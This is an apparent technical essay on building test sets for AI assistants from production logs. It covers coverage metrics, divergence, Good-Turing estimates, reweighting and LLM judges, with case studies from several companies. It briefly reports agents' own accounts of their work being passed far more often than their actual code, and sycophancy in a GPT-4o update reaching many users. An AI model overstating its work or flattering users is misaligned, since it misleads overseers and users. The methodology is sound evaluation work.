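Shah and colleagues warn of a feedback loop when the same model writes the categories and applies them. If the model leaves an intent off the list, it will probably put requests with that intent into an existing category, and the list will then seem complete. Their main safeguard is to have people check both the list and the labels. They also repeated the exercise with two other language models, which mostly produced the same five categories, but models trained on similar text may miss the same intents.

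They advise including an "Other" label and adding categories if it collects more than about 5% of the data. In the second study it collected nothing, but this is weak evidence that the list was complete, because almost any request fits one of five categories as broad as "learn" and "information retrieval". Such a list suited their comparison of search with chat, but the travel company could label stranded guests' requests "information retrieval" and never notice them.

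GPT-4 was also very consistent when it labelled the same conversations five times. Shah and colleagues count this in its favour, but a model can repeat the same mistake each time. A better check is for someone who knows the product to write their own labels for a sample of requests before seeing the model's list. The model should not see the test set's intents while it writes the categories, because it may reproduce them.

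### What clustering misses

Rare intents are the most serious gap. If the travel company divides 10,000 conversations into 100 clusters, the average cluster has 100 conversations, and the 50 from stranded guests are unlikely to form their own. Even if they did, a minimum cluster size could remove them. With a minimum of 50, which Annamalai and colleagues use as an example, the cluster would drop out of the results in any week with fewer than 50 such conversations.

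Clustering four weeks of logs together would give about 200 such conversations, and a larger k would make them more likely to form a cluster separate from the refunds. The company could also cluster only the conversations that failed. If the assistant fails all 50 guests, their conversations make up 0.5% of all traffic but 2% of the week's 2,490 failures. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is the wrong tool for anything much rarer, since it identifies only patterns that many conversations share.

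Clustering also works poorly on conversations with several requests, because each conversation gets one summary and one vector. Suppose a customer moves a flight to Friday and then asks for a wheelchair at the gate. If the summary mentions only the flight, the wheelchair request won't appear in any cluster, however many customers make it. Long conversations on several topics were the main source of faulty summaries in Anthropic's manual check. The remedy is to have the model list every request in a conversation and embed each one separately. The CLINC150 results don't cover this problem, because every request in the dataset has a single intent, according to its documentation page, *oos eval*.

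Finally, two requests can share an intent but differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose that 3,000 of the 3,400 date changes involve one airline and succeed 95% of the time, while the other 400 involve several airlines and succeed 35% of the time. The cluster's overall success rate is (2,850 + 140)/3,400 ≈ 88%, which looks good. If all 80 of the cluster's test cases involve a single airline, the cluster appears well covered even though the team has no tests for changes involving several airlines.

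Both kinds of request have the summary "change the date of a flight", so a larger k would not reliably separate them. The team has to split the cluster by a feature other than topic, such as the number of airlines, customer messages or failed tool calls, and then check whether the test cases are spread across the same range.

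## Measuring how much live traffic the test set covers

Once live requests and test cases have intent labels, from clustering or a classifier, a team can calculate coverage. Coverage is the share of randomly sampled live requests whose intent has at least one test case. If 700 of 1,000 sampled requests to the travel company have covered intents, coverage is 70%, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points.

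### Coverage by traffic and by count

Measuring coverage by counting intents, without weighting them by how common they are, can be badly misleading. Suppose a bank's log contains 150 intents and its test set has cases for 149 of them. The test set covers 99% of the intents, but if the missing one is reporting a lost card, and a fifth of customers write about that, it covers only 80% of the traffic.

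*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) recounts that software engineers learned long ago not to judge reliability by counting bugs. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Likewise, writing test cases for 100 intents that each make up 0.01% of traffic adds one percentage point of coverage, while covering one intent with 10% of traffic adds ten.

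The usual definition counts an intent as covered even if it has only one test case. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) set a minimum number of examples and add up the share of traffic in categories that fall below it. The travel company's separate car-hire assistant, which handles only four intents and has 100 test cases, can illustrate the effect of this minimum.

| Intent | Share of traffic | Test cases | Passes |
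|---|---|---|---|
| Make a booking | 40% | 50 | 48 |
| Cancel a booking | 30% | 40 | 36 |
| Change a booking | 20% | 10 | 6 |
| Report an accident | 10% | 0 | none |

Coverage is 90% with a minimum of one case, but raising the minimum to 20 also excludes changes and lowers coverage to 70%. The 70% figure is fairer here because a pass rate based on ten cases has a margin of error of about 30 points.

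Traffic share also doesn't measure how much a failure matters. Pal and colleagues offer a version that multiplies each poorly covered category's share by a severity weight. In their example of a wearable sensor, falls have a weight of 1 and ordinary walking has a weight of 0.2. These weights are illustrative, and any team will have to debate its own, but a customer standing beside a wrecked car should surely get a higher weight than one who wants a later pick-up time.

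### How a small divergence can hide a missing intent

Researchers often compare a test set with live traffic using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which reduces the difference between two distributions to one number. Let P be the traffic shares and Q the test-set shares, and let M be their average, so that m = (p + q)/2 for each intent. The divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where a term with a share of zero counts as zero. With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. It runs from 0, when the two mixes are identical, to 1, when they have no category in common.

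| Intent | Traffic (p) | Test set (q) | Average (m) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a booking | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| Cancel a booking | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| Change a booking | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.012 |
| Report an accident | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.071 |

A tenth of the traffic has no tests, even though 0.07 looks like a close match on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row shows why the score is so low. For an intent with no test cases, m is half of p, so log₂(p/m) = 1 and the contribution is exactly p/2. A missing intent with 10% of traffic adds 0.05 bits, and one with 1% adds 0.005, which is too little to notice.

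Suppose the company replaces the 100 cases with 20 bookings, 20 cancellations, 30 changes and 30 accident reports. Every intent now has tests, but the divergence rises to 0.077 bits. A team that chose its test set by this figure would pick the old set, which has no accident reports. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in share, leads to the same bad choice because it is 0.2 for the old set and 0.3 for the new one.

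The share of traffic without tests can be at most twice the divergence in bits, because no intent's contribution is negative. With a divergence of 0.07 bits, up to 14% of traffic could have no tests. Chance also makes small values hard to interpret. If a team drew 200 test cases at random from traffic with 31 intents, the divergence would average roughly 0.03 bits, about as much as an untested intent with 5% of traffic would add.

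The measure is better at showing large mismatches. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared public benchmarks with 76,155 sessions in which a company's employees used a software agent called OpenClaw. SWE-bench, which consists of bug reports from code repositories, had a divergence of 0.615. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, had a divergence of 1.000, meaning it shared no task category with these sessions. Its scores therefore don't show how well an agent would do for those employees, though this doesn't make WebArena unrealistic.

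The divergence is also useful for checking whether a selection process has distorted the mix. Lv and colleagues cut the 76,155 sessions down to 281 test tasks, and the divergence stayed below 0.05 bits for task type, number of user turns, tools available and tool calls. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check that includes prompt length. In either use, the team should report the divergence alongside a list of the intents that have no tests.

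### Estimating the share of intents nobody has seen

A list of untested intents can include only those that somebody has found. Suppose the bank's 150 intents came from a random sample of 1,000 requests, and 40 of them appeared exactly once. The bank wants to know what share of its traffic has intents outside those 150.

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, is surprisingly simple:

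unseen share ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of intents seen exactly once and n is the number of requests sampled. For the bank this is 40/1,000, or 4%.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain the formula by leaving out one request at a time and treating it as if it had just arrived. Its intent is new if none of the other 999 requests shares it, which is true only of the 40 requests whose intents appear once. Since 40 of the 1,000 requests have a new intent when left out, the next real request should have one about 4% of the time.

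If the test set covers the intents of 80% of the requests in a random sample, coverage is about 80%. The 4% estimate is normally part of the remaining 20%, so it should not be subtracted from coverage. The estimate matters once the team has written tests from the sample. If the bank adds cases for lost cards, all 150 intents will have tests, and coverage measured on the same 1,000 requests will be 100%, but coverage of new traffic will be about 96%. Measuring coverage on the requests that supplied the tests is a form of adaptive overfitting, and the remedy is again a fresh sample.

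*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method to software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how many animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet caught. Böhme applied it to fuzzers, programs that feed random inputs to another program to make it crash, and treated each path that inputs took through the code as a species. After 12 hours on an image library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths that only one input had taken, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program, so these figures were also upper limits on the chance that the next one would.

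Counting the categories seen once uses the whole sample and is much steadier than looking at how long ago the last new path turned up. Böhme found that the time since the last new path was very unreliable, sometimes changing by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. The saturation rule in error analysis relies on a similar signal.

Böhme also gives formulas for deciding whether to keep looking for new intents. If f₂ intents appear exactly twice, the number of unseen intents is at least about f₁²/(2f₂). With f₂ = 20, the bank has 40² / 40 = 40 or more intents still to find, averaging no more than 0.1% of traffic each. Labelling another 1,000 requests should reveal about 25 of them and reduce the unseen share of traffic from 4% to about 1.5%. Ecologists advise against projecting beyond twice the original sample size.

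### When the Good-Turing estimate fails

With 40 intents seen once and 20 seen twice, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the bank's unseen share is probably between 2% and 6%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error across all mixes of intents at about 0.61/n, so the typical error for 1,000 requests is at most 2.5 points. Strict guarantees are much weaker. One quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) allows, at 95% confidence, an error of 16 points for this sample size. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) reports estimators with about 80% of Good-Turing's squared error, but this reduces the typical error by only a tenth, so few product teams need them.

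Broken assumptions distort the estimate more than sampling error does. The estimate requires independent requests from a stable mix, but consecutive requests are rarely independent. If every customer sent each request twice, no intent would appear exactly once and the estimate would be zero, even if many intents remained unseen. Pananjady and colleagues show that when data tends to repeat itself, the error may not shrink as the sample grows. They address this by leaving out the neighbouring observations as well as the one under test. A team with a full log can more easily sample at random from several weeks and take one conversation per customer.

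Even then, the result applies only to the weeks in the sample. A new product or an airline strike can bring intents that were absent from earlier traffic, and calculations based on old logs can't account for them. Böhme notes a similar limit in ecology, where a net can't catch species smaller than its mesh. In the same way, requests that a chat window blocks never reach the log.

The estimate also depends on how requests are labeled. A classifier that assigns new intents to known ones makes it far too low. If a language model writes labels freely, the estimate may be too high, because the model might label one request "move my flight" and another "change travel date", which counts as two intents that appear once instead of one that appears twice. Somebody should read all the requests whose intents appear only once, since the estimate depends entirely on them, and the bank has only 40.

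### Reweighting the test score

When a test set has the right intents in the wrong proportions, the team can correct the score without writing new cases by multiplying each intent's pass rate by that intent's share of traffic and adding the results. Software engineers have long weighted tests by expected use. They call the mix of uses an operational profile, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) takes the concept from Musa's 1993 work.

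The car-hire assistant passes 90 of its 100 cases, a score of 90%. Its pass rates are 96% for bookings, 90% for cancellations and 60% for changes, so the weighted sum is

0.40 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.384 + 0.270 + 0.120 = 0.774.

These three intents make up 90% of traffic, so estimated success on covered traffic is 0.774/0.90 = 86.0%. The plain score was four points too high because the test set had few cases of the intent with the highest failure rate.

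The same test results can imply different success rates for different customers. If 60% of a corporate client's requests are changes to bookings, 20% are new bookings and 20% are cancellations, its expected success rate is 73.2%. Zhao therefore argues that anyone reporting a reliability figure should always state the users and conditions it applies to.

Reweighting also lets a test set differ from the proportions of live traffic. A team can test rare or failure-prone intents more heavily, then give those results less weight in the final score. The earlier alternative set, with 30 accident reports, would be the better test set even though it had a higher divergence than the original.

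The original set contains no accident reports, so they have no pass rate to reweight. The same calculation can be done by giving each case a weight of p/q, where p is its intent's share of traffic and q is that intent's share of the test set. The weight is 0.8 for a booking, 0.75 for a cancellation and 2 for a change. For an accident report it would be 0.10/0, which is undefined.

According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), reweighting can recover the live result if the test data includes everything that occurs in live use and cases of the same kind have the same outcomes in testing and in live use. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) includes the first condition in its definition of a deployment-weighted score.

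The company can still calculate a range for overall live success. Live success is 77.4% if the assistant fails every accident report and 87.4% if it handles all of them. Reporting 86.0% for all traffic would assume that it handles accident reports as well as everything else. The company can narrow the range only by grading accident reports. The range is always as wide as the share of traffic the test set doesn't cover, so it would be 30 points for the travel company's main assistant.

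An intent with very few cases causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose the car-hire test set had 55 bookings, 44 cancellations and one change. That one change would represent 20% of all traffic, so the weighted sum would differ by 20 points depending on whether it passed. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for case weights w, measures how much information is left after weighting. It is about 86 for the original 100 cases and 18 for the set with one change.

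*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which uses the formula to compare simulated consumers with real ones, treats anything above 10% of the original sample as adequate. By that rule 18 out of 100 would pass, which seems too lenient when one case can change the result so much. Like the divergence, the formula also misses any kind of traffic that the test set leaves out. Accident reports have no test cases, so they add nothing to either sum, and the original test set's 86 looks fine despite the gap.

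The traffic shares are also estimates. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include this uncertainty in their final result. They tested a system that reads hazard statements from chemical records and assumed that 20% of its inputs would be the simpler kind. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range for the system's failure rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty still came from having too few test results, as it likely would for a team with a large log and 200 test cases.

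### How finely to split intents

All these figures depend on what counts as one intent. Splitting an intent in two never raises coverage and may lower it, because one half may have no tests. The split can raise the divergence and the Good-Turing estimate but not lower them. It can move a reweighted score in either direction.

The travel company, for example, has no tests for date changes across several airlines, and these requests make up 4% of its traffic. If it classifies these requests as a separate intent, its coverage falls from 70% to 66%, although neither the assistant nor the test set has changed.

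Lv and colleagues sort their 281 tasks into five types, each with at least 24 tasks, and into 31 subtypes, ten of which have fewer than five tasks. The divergence between the task mix and the original sessions also depends on the categories. It is 0.029 bits with the five types, but 0.146 bits with the taxonomy they use to compare benchmarks.

Pal and colleagues sorted recordings of physical activity into 14 activities, then split those by the tilt of the sensor to get 44 categories, and again by intensity to get 78. The share of data in categories with too few examples rose with each split. When they divided a second set of recordings even more finely, about 95% of the data was in categories with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure from hospital diagnoses and conclude that such gaps are a general property of deployed systems. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems,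 because the hospital data had only 275 admissions spread over detailed diagnosis codes, and almost any dataset will have few examples per category if the categories are fine enough.

The measures become useless when intent labels are extremely broad or extremely narrow. If all requests share one intent, a single test case gives 100% coverage and the unseen share is zero. If every request has its own intent, the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share is 100%. A team under pressure to report better coverage could raise the figure by merging labels.

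Tunctürk and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing categories whose members are equally difficult. By that rule, date changes across several airlines should be a separate intent, because they fail far more often than other date changes. If requests to move a flight to Friday and to Saturday succeed equally often and use the same tools and prompt rules, splitting them only makes the numbers noisier. The team should keep the same labels across releases, and if it revises them, it should recalculate the earlier figures with the new labels before comparing releases.

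## Building tests from logged requests

The travel company now knows that its test set has no cases for name corrections or invoices, and its log holds thousands of requests for both. But a log entry needs work before it can serve as a test, because it contains personal data, depends on a booking that has since changed, and includes no definition of a good answer.

### From log entry to test case

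Take the customer who typed Jon instead of John. The company might convert that request like this:

| | In the log | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "flying tmrw and i typed Jon not John will they let me on??" | "flying tmrw and i typed Ane not Anne will they let me on??" |
| Booking | A real customer's record, which staff have since corrected | An invented record that still contains the mistake |
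| Time | 9 p.m. on 3 June | A clock fixed at 9 p.m. on the day before the flight |
| Tools | The live booking system | A copy that the assistant can change safely |
| Result | Whatever the assistant replied | Conditions for a pass: the ticket says Anne, the rest of the booking is unchanged, and the reply tells the customer so |

The company should convert several requests for each uncovered intent into tests, including some the assistant handled well. Where the log has too few examples, *AI Evals* suggests listing the ways requests vary, choosing combinations of them, and having a language model write a message for each combination. For name corrections, the list might include the size of the mistake, the time left before departure and the number of airlines. Invented messages can't show how common a failure is, and they often lack the oddities of real ones, so the company should prefer logged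 requests when it has them.

Removing personal data can ruin a test. If a redaction tool replaced both names with "[NAME]", it would erase the spelling mistake that the request is about. The company should instead invent two names that differ by one letter, and keep the customer's typos. Redaction tools also miss things, so someone has to check their output. Lv and colleagues had a person review every task in RealClawBench for privacy, then audited all 281 again after removing identifying details. They rejected any task that they could not make safe without changing its meaning. This is the right rule for privacy, but it removes the most personal requests first. The travel company might lose the request from the customer whose medicine was in a lost bag, and would then have to invent a replacement.

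Next, the company rebuilds the booking as it was before the assistant touched it. The trace usually contains the information needed, because it includes the booking system's responses to the assistant's tool calls. Some tools are impossible to copy. At the technology company T-Tech, Tsymboi and colleagues test requests that call other teams' live systems, where a test call could have real effects. Instead of running the model's proposed call, they compare it with calls that experts have approved. The model has to choose the right tool, include the required arguments and give exact values for things like numbers. For free text, such as the body of a message, it only has to write something, so it could put a false statement there and still pass.

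The last part of the test is either a reference answer (an example of a correct response) or a rubric (a list of criteria). The logged reply is a poor reference because it may be wrong, as 40% of this company's replies to name corrections are. A conversation that ended with a human agent is a better source, but it needs editing too. For example, if the agent corrected the name and also offered a £10 voucher, a test that required the voucher would fail good replies that didn't offer it.

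This problem has appeared in coding tests. For *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) built tests at Meta from code changes that developers had already merged. An LLM judge compared each agent's work with the merged version. Engineers reviewed 58 of the judge's verdicts and found five wrong. In all five, the judge had failed an agent for leaving out details that were in the merged code but not in the task description.

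Before adding a case, the company should test the grader on answers whose correct grades it already knows. A correct answer has to pass, while an empty answer has to fail, as does a reply that claims to have fixed the name when the name on the booking is still Ane. Shahidi and colleagues did this on 142 tasks. Their judge always passed the merged code and never passed a solution to a different task or a change that only added a comment. It was less reliable on partly finished work, passing 8% to 28% of solutions that contained only half of the changed files.

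They also gave a judge only the agent's account of what it had done. That judge passed 90% to 96% of attempts, while the judge that saw the code passed 64% to 73%. Similarly, a judge for the travel company should see the booking record as well as the conversation.

### T-Tech's sample of 200 applications

T-Tech runs one language model for more than 200 internal applications, and the model handles 116 million requests a month. Tsymboi and colleagues began with an error analysis in which three annotators labeled each of 2,500 responses with its main failure.

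| Main failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong classification | 36.0% |
| Wrong format, such as invalid JSON or excessive length | 21.0% |
| Other broken instructions, such as tone or banned words | 16.9% |
| Missing or wrong knowledge | 19.0% |
| Wrong language | 5.0% |
| Other | 2.1% |

Formatting and other instruction errors together made up 37.9%, the largest group. The annotators agreed only moderately, so the narrow lead over classification errors may not mean much. Instruction errors are easier to test for, though, because code can often detect them. T-Tech had a language model extract the constraints from logged prompts and write a small program to check each one. About a third of the prompts had programs that passed T-Tech's quality checks, giving 1,000 test prompts with around 1,800 automatic checks.

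For its broader test set, T-Tech had to choose from about 100,000 logged requests a month. Many came from software that fills in a template, so thousands of prompts differed only in a name or a number. A random sample matched the traffic but was full of near-duplicates. Repeatedly adding the request least like those already chosen produces variety, but it favours unusual requests, so the proportions no longer match the traffic.

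Tsymboi and colleagues wrote a sampler that takes account of templates. It works in four steps:

1. Replace the variable parts of each prompt, such as numbers, identifiers and long quoted strings, with placeholders.
2. Group prompts that are now nearly identical. "Move booking AB123 to 4 June" and "Move booking CD456 to 9 July" would fall into one group.
3. Give each group a number of places in proportion to the square root of its size.
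4. Within each group, choose the requests whose variable parts differ most.

Sampling in proportion to the square root of each group's size keeps large groups from filling nearly the whole test set. If three templates account for 10,000 requests, 100 requests and one request, sampling in proportion to traffic would give them 99%, 1% and 0.01% of the places. The square roots are 100, 10 and 1, so the shares become 90%, 9% and 0.9%.

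T-Tech measured variety as the average difference in wording between pairs of prompts. It compared each sample with live traffic using the Jensen-Shannon distance, where a lower value means a closer match. This distance is normally the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so 0.281 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.08.

| Sampling method | Variety | Distance by model requested | By prompt length | By application | By task type |
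|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Most different first | 0.944 | 0.403 | 0.295 | 0.683 | 0.019 |
| Template-aware | 0.953 | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

The template-aware sample was slightly more varied than the one built purely for variety, and much closer to live traffic. Its mix of applications was still far from a random sample's, so anyone using its pass rate to estimate live success should reweight it. The variety measure also reflects wording rather than intent. The sampler would put two differently worded refund requests in separate groups, so a test set could score well on variety while missing an intent.

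A company whose customers type their own messages will have fewer templates than T-Tech. It can still use the first two steps to remove near-copies, so that one success or failure isn't counted many times.

### Checking a judge against people

Where code can't decide whether an answer is good, teams use an LLM judge, and they need to know how often it agrees with people. Raw agreement can mislead. If people pass 90 of 100 replies and the judge passes all 100, the two agree 90% of the time, even though the judge missed all 10 bad replies.

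Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two fail rates. Here that is 1.00 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.90. Kappa for a judge that passes everything is therefore (0.90 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0, meaning its agreement is no better than chance.

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Meta, where a language model sorted requests to a coding assistant into those automated tests could check and those they could not. In a sample of 100 requests, the model had put 50 in each group. Two people, after discussion, split the same requests 57 to 43. The model's labels matched theirs on 87 requests. Chance agreement was 0.50 × 0.57 + 0.50 × 0.43 = 0.50, so kappa was (0.87 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.74. Before their discussion, the two people had agreed on 85 requests, with a kappa of 0.70.

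Kappa counts both kinds of mistake equally, but they have different consequences. In ten of its 13 errors, the model rejected a usable request, and in only three did it accept an unusable one. For a judge, *AI Evals* recommends tracking two rates: the share of bad answers it catches and the share of good answers it passes. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad answers and passes 95% of good ones, and 50 of 1,000 replies are bad. It will flag 40 bad replies and about 48 good ones, so more than half of the replies it flags will be good, even though both rates are high.

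The same guide suggests 100 to 200 human labels for each type of failure. It suggests using 10% to 20% of them as examples in the judge's prompt and splitting the rest evenly between improving the prompt and a single final check. Without that final check, a team can overfit its judge to the labels just as it can overfit its product to the tests.

T-Tech's first judge compared two answers to a request and picked the better one, regardless of the type of task. Its kappa with expert annotators was 0.62. Tsymboi and colleagues found that the disagreements depended on the type of task, so they began judging each type differently.

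Classification and information extraction requests, about 63% of traffic, usually have a right answer. For these, a language model wrote reference answers and annotators checked them. The annotators accepted 97.7% of the classification answers unchanged but only 85.2% of the extraction answers, so without this check about one in seven extraction references would have been faulty.

Summarization and other writing tasks have no single right answer. For these, the team generated a checklist for each request and tried several ways of using it.

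| Judging method | Kappa on summaries | Kappa on other written content |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer, with no checklist | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Pick the better answer, with the checklist as guidance | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Grade every item, then combine the grades by a fixed rule | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Grade every item, then give an overall verdict | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Grading every item made the judge worse on summaries and much better on other written content. This difference would have been hard to predict, which is a good reason to test a judge on each type of task separately. For the other written content, removing the subjective items made it harder to reconstruct people's overall verdicts from their grades on individual items, and kappa fell from 0.87 to 0.49.

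With the best method for each type of task, the average kappa rose from 0.62 to 0.85. Part of that rise came from an easier question on tasks with a right answer. The old judge had to predict which of two answers people would prefer, while the new one only has to check whether an answer is correct. The written tasks are a fairer comparison because their question stayed the same, and their kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.72. Choosing the highest of four results also slightly inflates the best method's kappa.

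Two judges can rank agents in the same order but give them different scores. In companion tests, Shahidi and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. Their rankings matched, but Claude's scores were about 11.5 points higher. A company that changes its judge should regrade the old version's answers with the new judge before comparing scores.

### Shopify's assistant for merchants

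*Building production-ready agentic systems* (2025) describes how Shopify, which makes software for online shops, tests its assistant, Sidekick. Merchants use Sidekick for tasks such as finding their customers in Toronto or writing a product description. Shopify replaced its "golden" sets of hand-picked cases and approved answers with "ground truth sets", which it samples from real merchant conversations to reflect the mix of requests in production. Its staff write the grading criteria after reviewing those conversations.

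At least three product experts label each conversation, and Shopify measures how well they agree. It then revises its judges' prompts until the judges' labels come close to the experts'. The judges started with a kappa of 0.02, barely better than chance, and reached 0.61, compared with 0.69 between people. If the judge and the experts each passed half of the conversations, those figures would correspond to raw agreement of 51%, 80.5% and 84.5%. Shopify also replaces one of the human labellers with the judge at random, and trusts the judge once people have trouble telling which labels came from it.

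Shopify treats the rate at which people agree with each other as the most a judge can achieve. That is a sensible target, but a judge can exceed it. In another part of Meta's study, two people deciding whether a test was relevant to a code change agreed only 70% of the time, yet a language model matched the answers they settled on after discussion 86% of the time. Discussion removes some of the individual mistakes that make two people disagree.

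Low agreement between people can also mean the criterion is vague. *AI Evals* prefers a single expert in most small and medium-sized companies, because one person's decisions are quicker and more consistent. With several labellers, it recommends that they label separately, find the rule behind each disagreement, rewrite that rule and relabel the affected cases. One expert is probably enough for the travel company, but a second person would have to label a sample for the company to measure how debatable its labels are.

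Toloka, a company that supplies human labellers, describes how it does some of this work for Shopify. Its staff label conversations with identifying details removed, without seeing the judge's verdict. Each week Shopify reviews a sample of their labels and traces every disagreement to a mistake, an ambiguous guideline or a new kind of case. The sample shrinks as agreement improves. For the skill that groups customers into segments, changing only the judge's prompt raised its accuracy from 75% to 89% in a month. Toloka is advertising its own service, but it gives useful examples of queries that run without errors and are still wrong, such as one where the assistant has written "last month" as fixed dates that will be out of date next year.

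Shopify also has direct evidence of what hand-written tests miss. *Flow generation through natural language* (2026) describes how the company trained its own model to build automated workflows from merchants' requests. The feature had not launched, so there were no conversations to sample. Instead, the team took workflows that merchants had built by hand and had a language model invent a request that could have led to each one. The team then tested the trained model on 300 hand-written examples meant to cover the full range of expected use.

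The new model matched the existing agent on those tests. Shopify then gave it 1% of live traffic, and merchants switched on its workflows 35% less often than the existing agent's. Merchants were asking to edit workflows they already had, set up emails and connect other companies' software, and sometimes they only had a question. The 300 examples had not covered these requests.

Shopify calls the switch-on rate noisy because it depends on merchants as well as the model. The company does not publish the rates, but its team confirmed the gap by grading conversations. Email workflows accounted for 25% of failures, and varied conditions for another 16%. The team then added examples of the missing kinds of request to the training data and closed the gap in two weeks. Starting with invented cases was reasonable when there was no log, and a small release provided a log before most merchants saw the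 new model.

The same project shows how closely a test should copy live conditions. One tool was called "flow_app_agent_task_search" in the training data but "task_search" in production. Removing the extra prefix and matching the order in which the prompt listed the tools both improved accuracy. A model trained on one exact format is probably more sensitive to such differences than a general one, but copying names and order from the log takes little work.

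### Tests for coding agents

Coding agent logs are a good source of tests because the final code shows what the user accepted. Three projects build tests from these logs in different ways.

| | CursorBench | REAP | RealClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose requests | Engineers at Cursor, which makes a coding tool | Developers at Meta using one internal assistant | Employees of an organisation that runs the OpenClaw agent |
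| Wording | Short and often ambiguous | Exactly as typed | Rewritten to make sense alone |
| Grading | AI agents that inspect the work | Software tests that fail without the accepted change | Programs that check the final files and output |

For CursorBench, Cursor traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives the company both a request and an accepted solution, as Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. As of March 2026, the benchmark was on its third version, whose tasks were about twice as large as those in the first. One task consists of an error report and the word "fix", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent has to notice. Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results, lists planning, code review and understanding a codebase among the other kinds of task. Many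 of these tasks would be hard to grade with ordinary software tests, so Cursor uses agents as graders.

Jha and colleagues at Meta score an agent by whether it makes chosen software tests succeed, without using LLM judges. They take a request that led to one accepted code change, remove that change from today's code, and give the agent the same request. They use today's code, even though returning to the old code would be simpler, because Meta's search tools cover only the latest version and some of its older programming tools expire within 30 days.

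Choosing those tests is the hard part. Jha and colleagues first kept any test that failed once without the accepted change. Some had failed only because of a timeout or server error. These tests later passed even when the agent had done nothing, which inflated scores. The current method discards tests unrelated to the change, then runs the others three times. The first two runs let the servers warm up, so only a failure on the third counts. The researchers also remove requests that name the accepted change, since an agent could use the name to look up the answer.

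Meta started with tens of thousands of code changes and ended with 132 tasks. Five leading models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them. RealClawBench's 281 tasks were also heavily filtered, with quality screening alone cutting 40,713 sessions to 6,995. Each filter is defensible, but together they favour requests that are clear and easy to check. Jha and colleagues say their scores probably reflect cleaner, better-specified work than their traffic as a whole. A support team should therefore recalculate coverage after converting its requests into tests, because an intent that is common in the sample can be missing from the finished tests.

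Lv and colleagues limited the damage by choosing which kinds of session to include before applying the strictest filters. They also reserved places for rare categories. But they rewrote each request as a complete instruction, filling in what the original conversation left unsaid. The rewritten requests are easier to grade but no longer test whether the agent can work out what a vague request means. The travel company should keep its customers' wording wherever it can, and put missing context in the earlier messages or the booking record.

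CursorBench and Meta's tests are also biased because both require a finished change that somebody accepted. This excludes requests where the assistant failed so badly that the user gave up, which are often the ones a team most needs to test. A support team that built tests only from resolved conversations would also miss its worst failures. To include them, it will have to write the correct answers itself.

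Whose requests go into the tests also matters. Meta's assistant serves Meta's own developers, so testing on their requests makes sense. Cursor sells its tool to other companies, but its own engineers know the product unusually well, work on one company's code and may never ask what a confused new customer would ask. Jain reports that CursorBench's ranking of models matches Cursor's live measurements more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. This is somewhat reassuring, but the rankings could agree even if the tests left out whole kinds of customer request.

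Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, finished behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding benchmarks but ahead of them on CursorBench, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The model may be better at the work people do in Cursor. It may also suit the habits of the engineers who supplied CursorBench's tasks. Tests built from sessions shared by a random sample of consenting customers would help distinguish between these explanations.

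### Which tests are worth writing

Test builders disagree about how far to go beyond logged requests. *AI Evals* takes the narrower view: "Write evaluators for errors you discover, not errors you imagine." A language model can fail in endless ways, so a team that tries to list them in advance will spend months measuring problems that never occur. Shopify likewise gave up trying to anticipate every interaction, and its 300 workflow examples are good evidence for that decision.

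Critics of OpenAI's GPT-4o update took the opposing view, that a team should test everything its specification requires, whether or not the log contains a failure. They have a strong case, because waiting to find sycophancy in live traffic meant exposing hundreds of millions of people to it.

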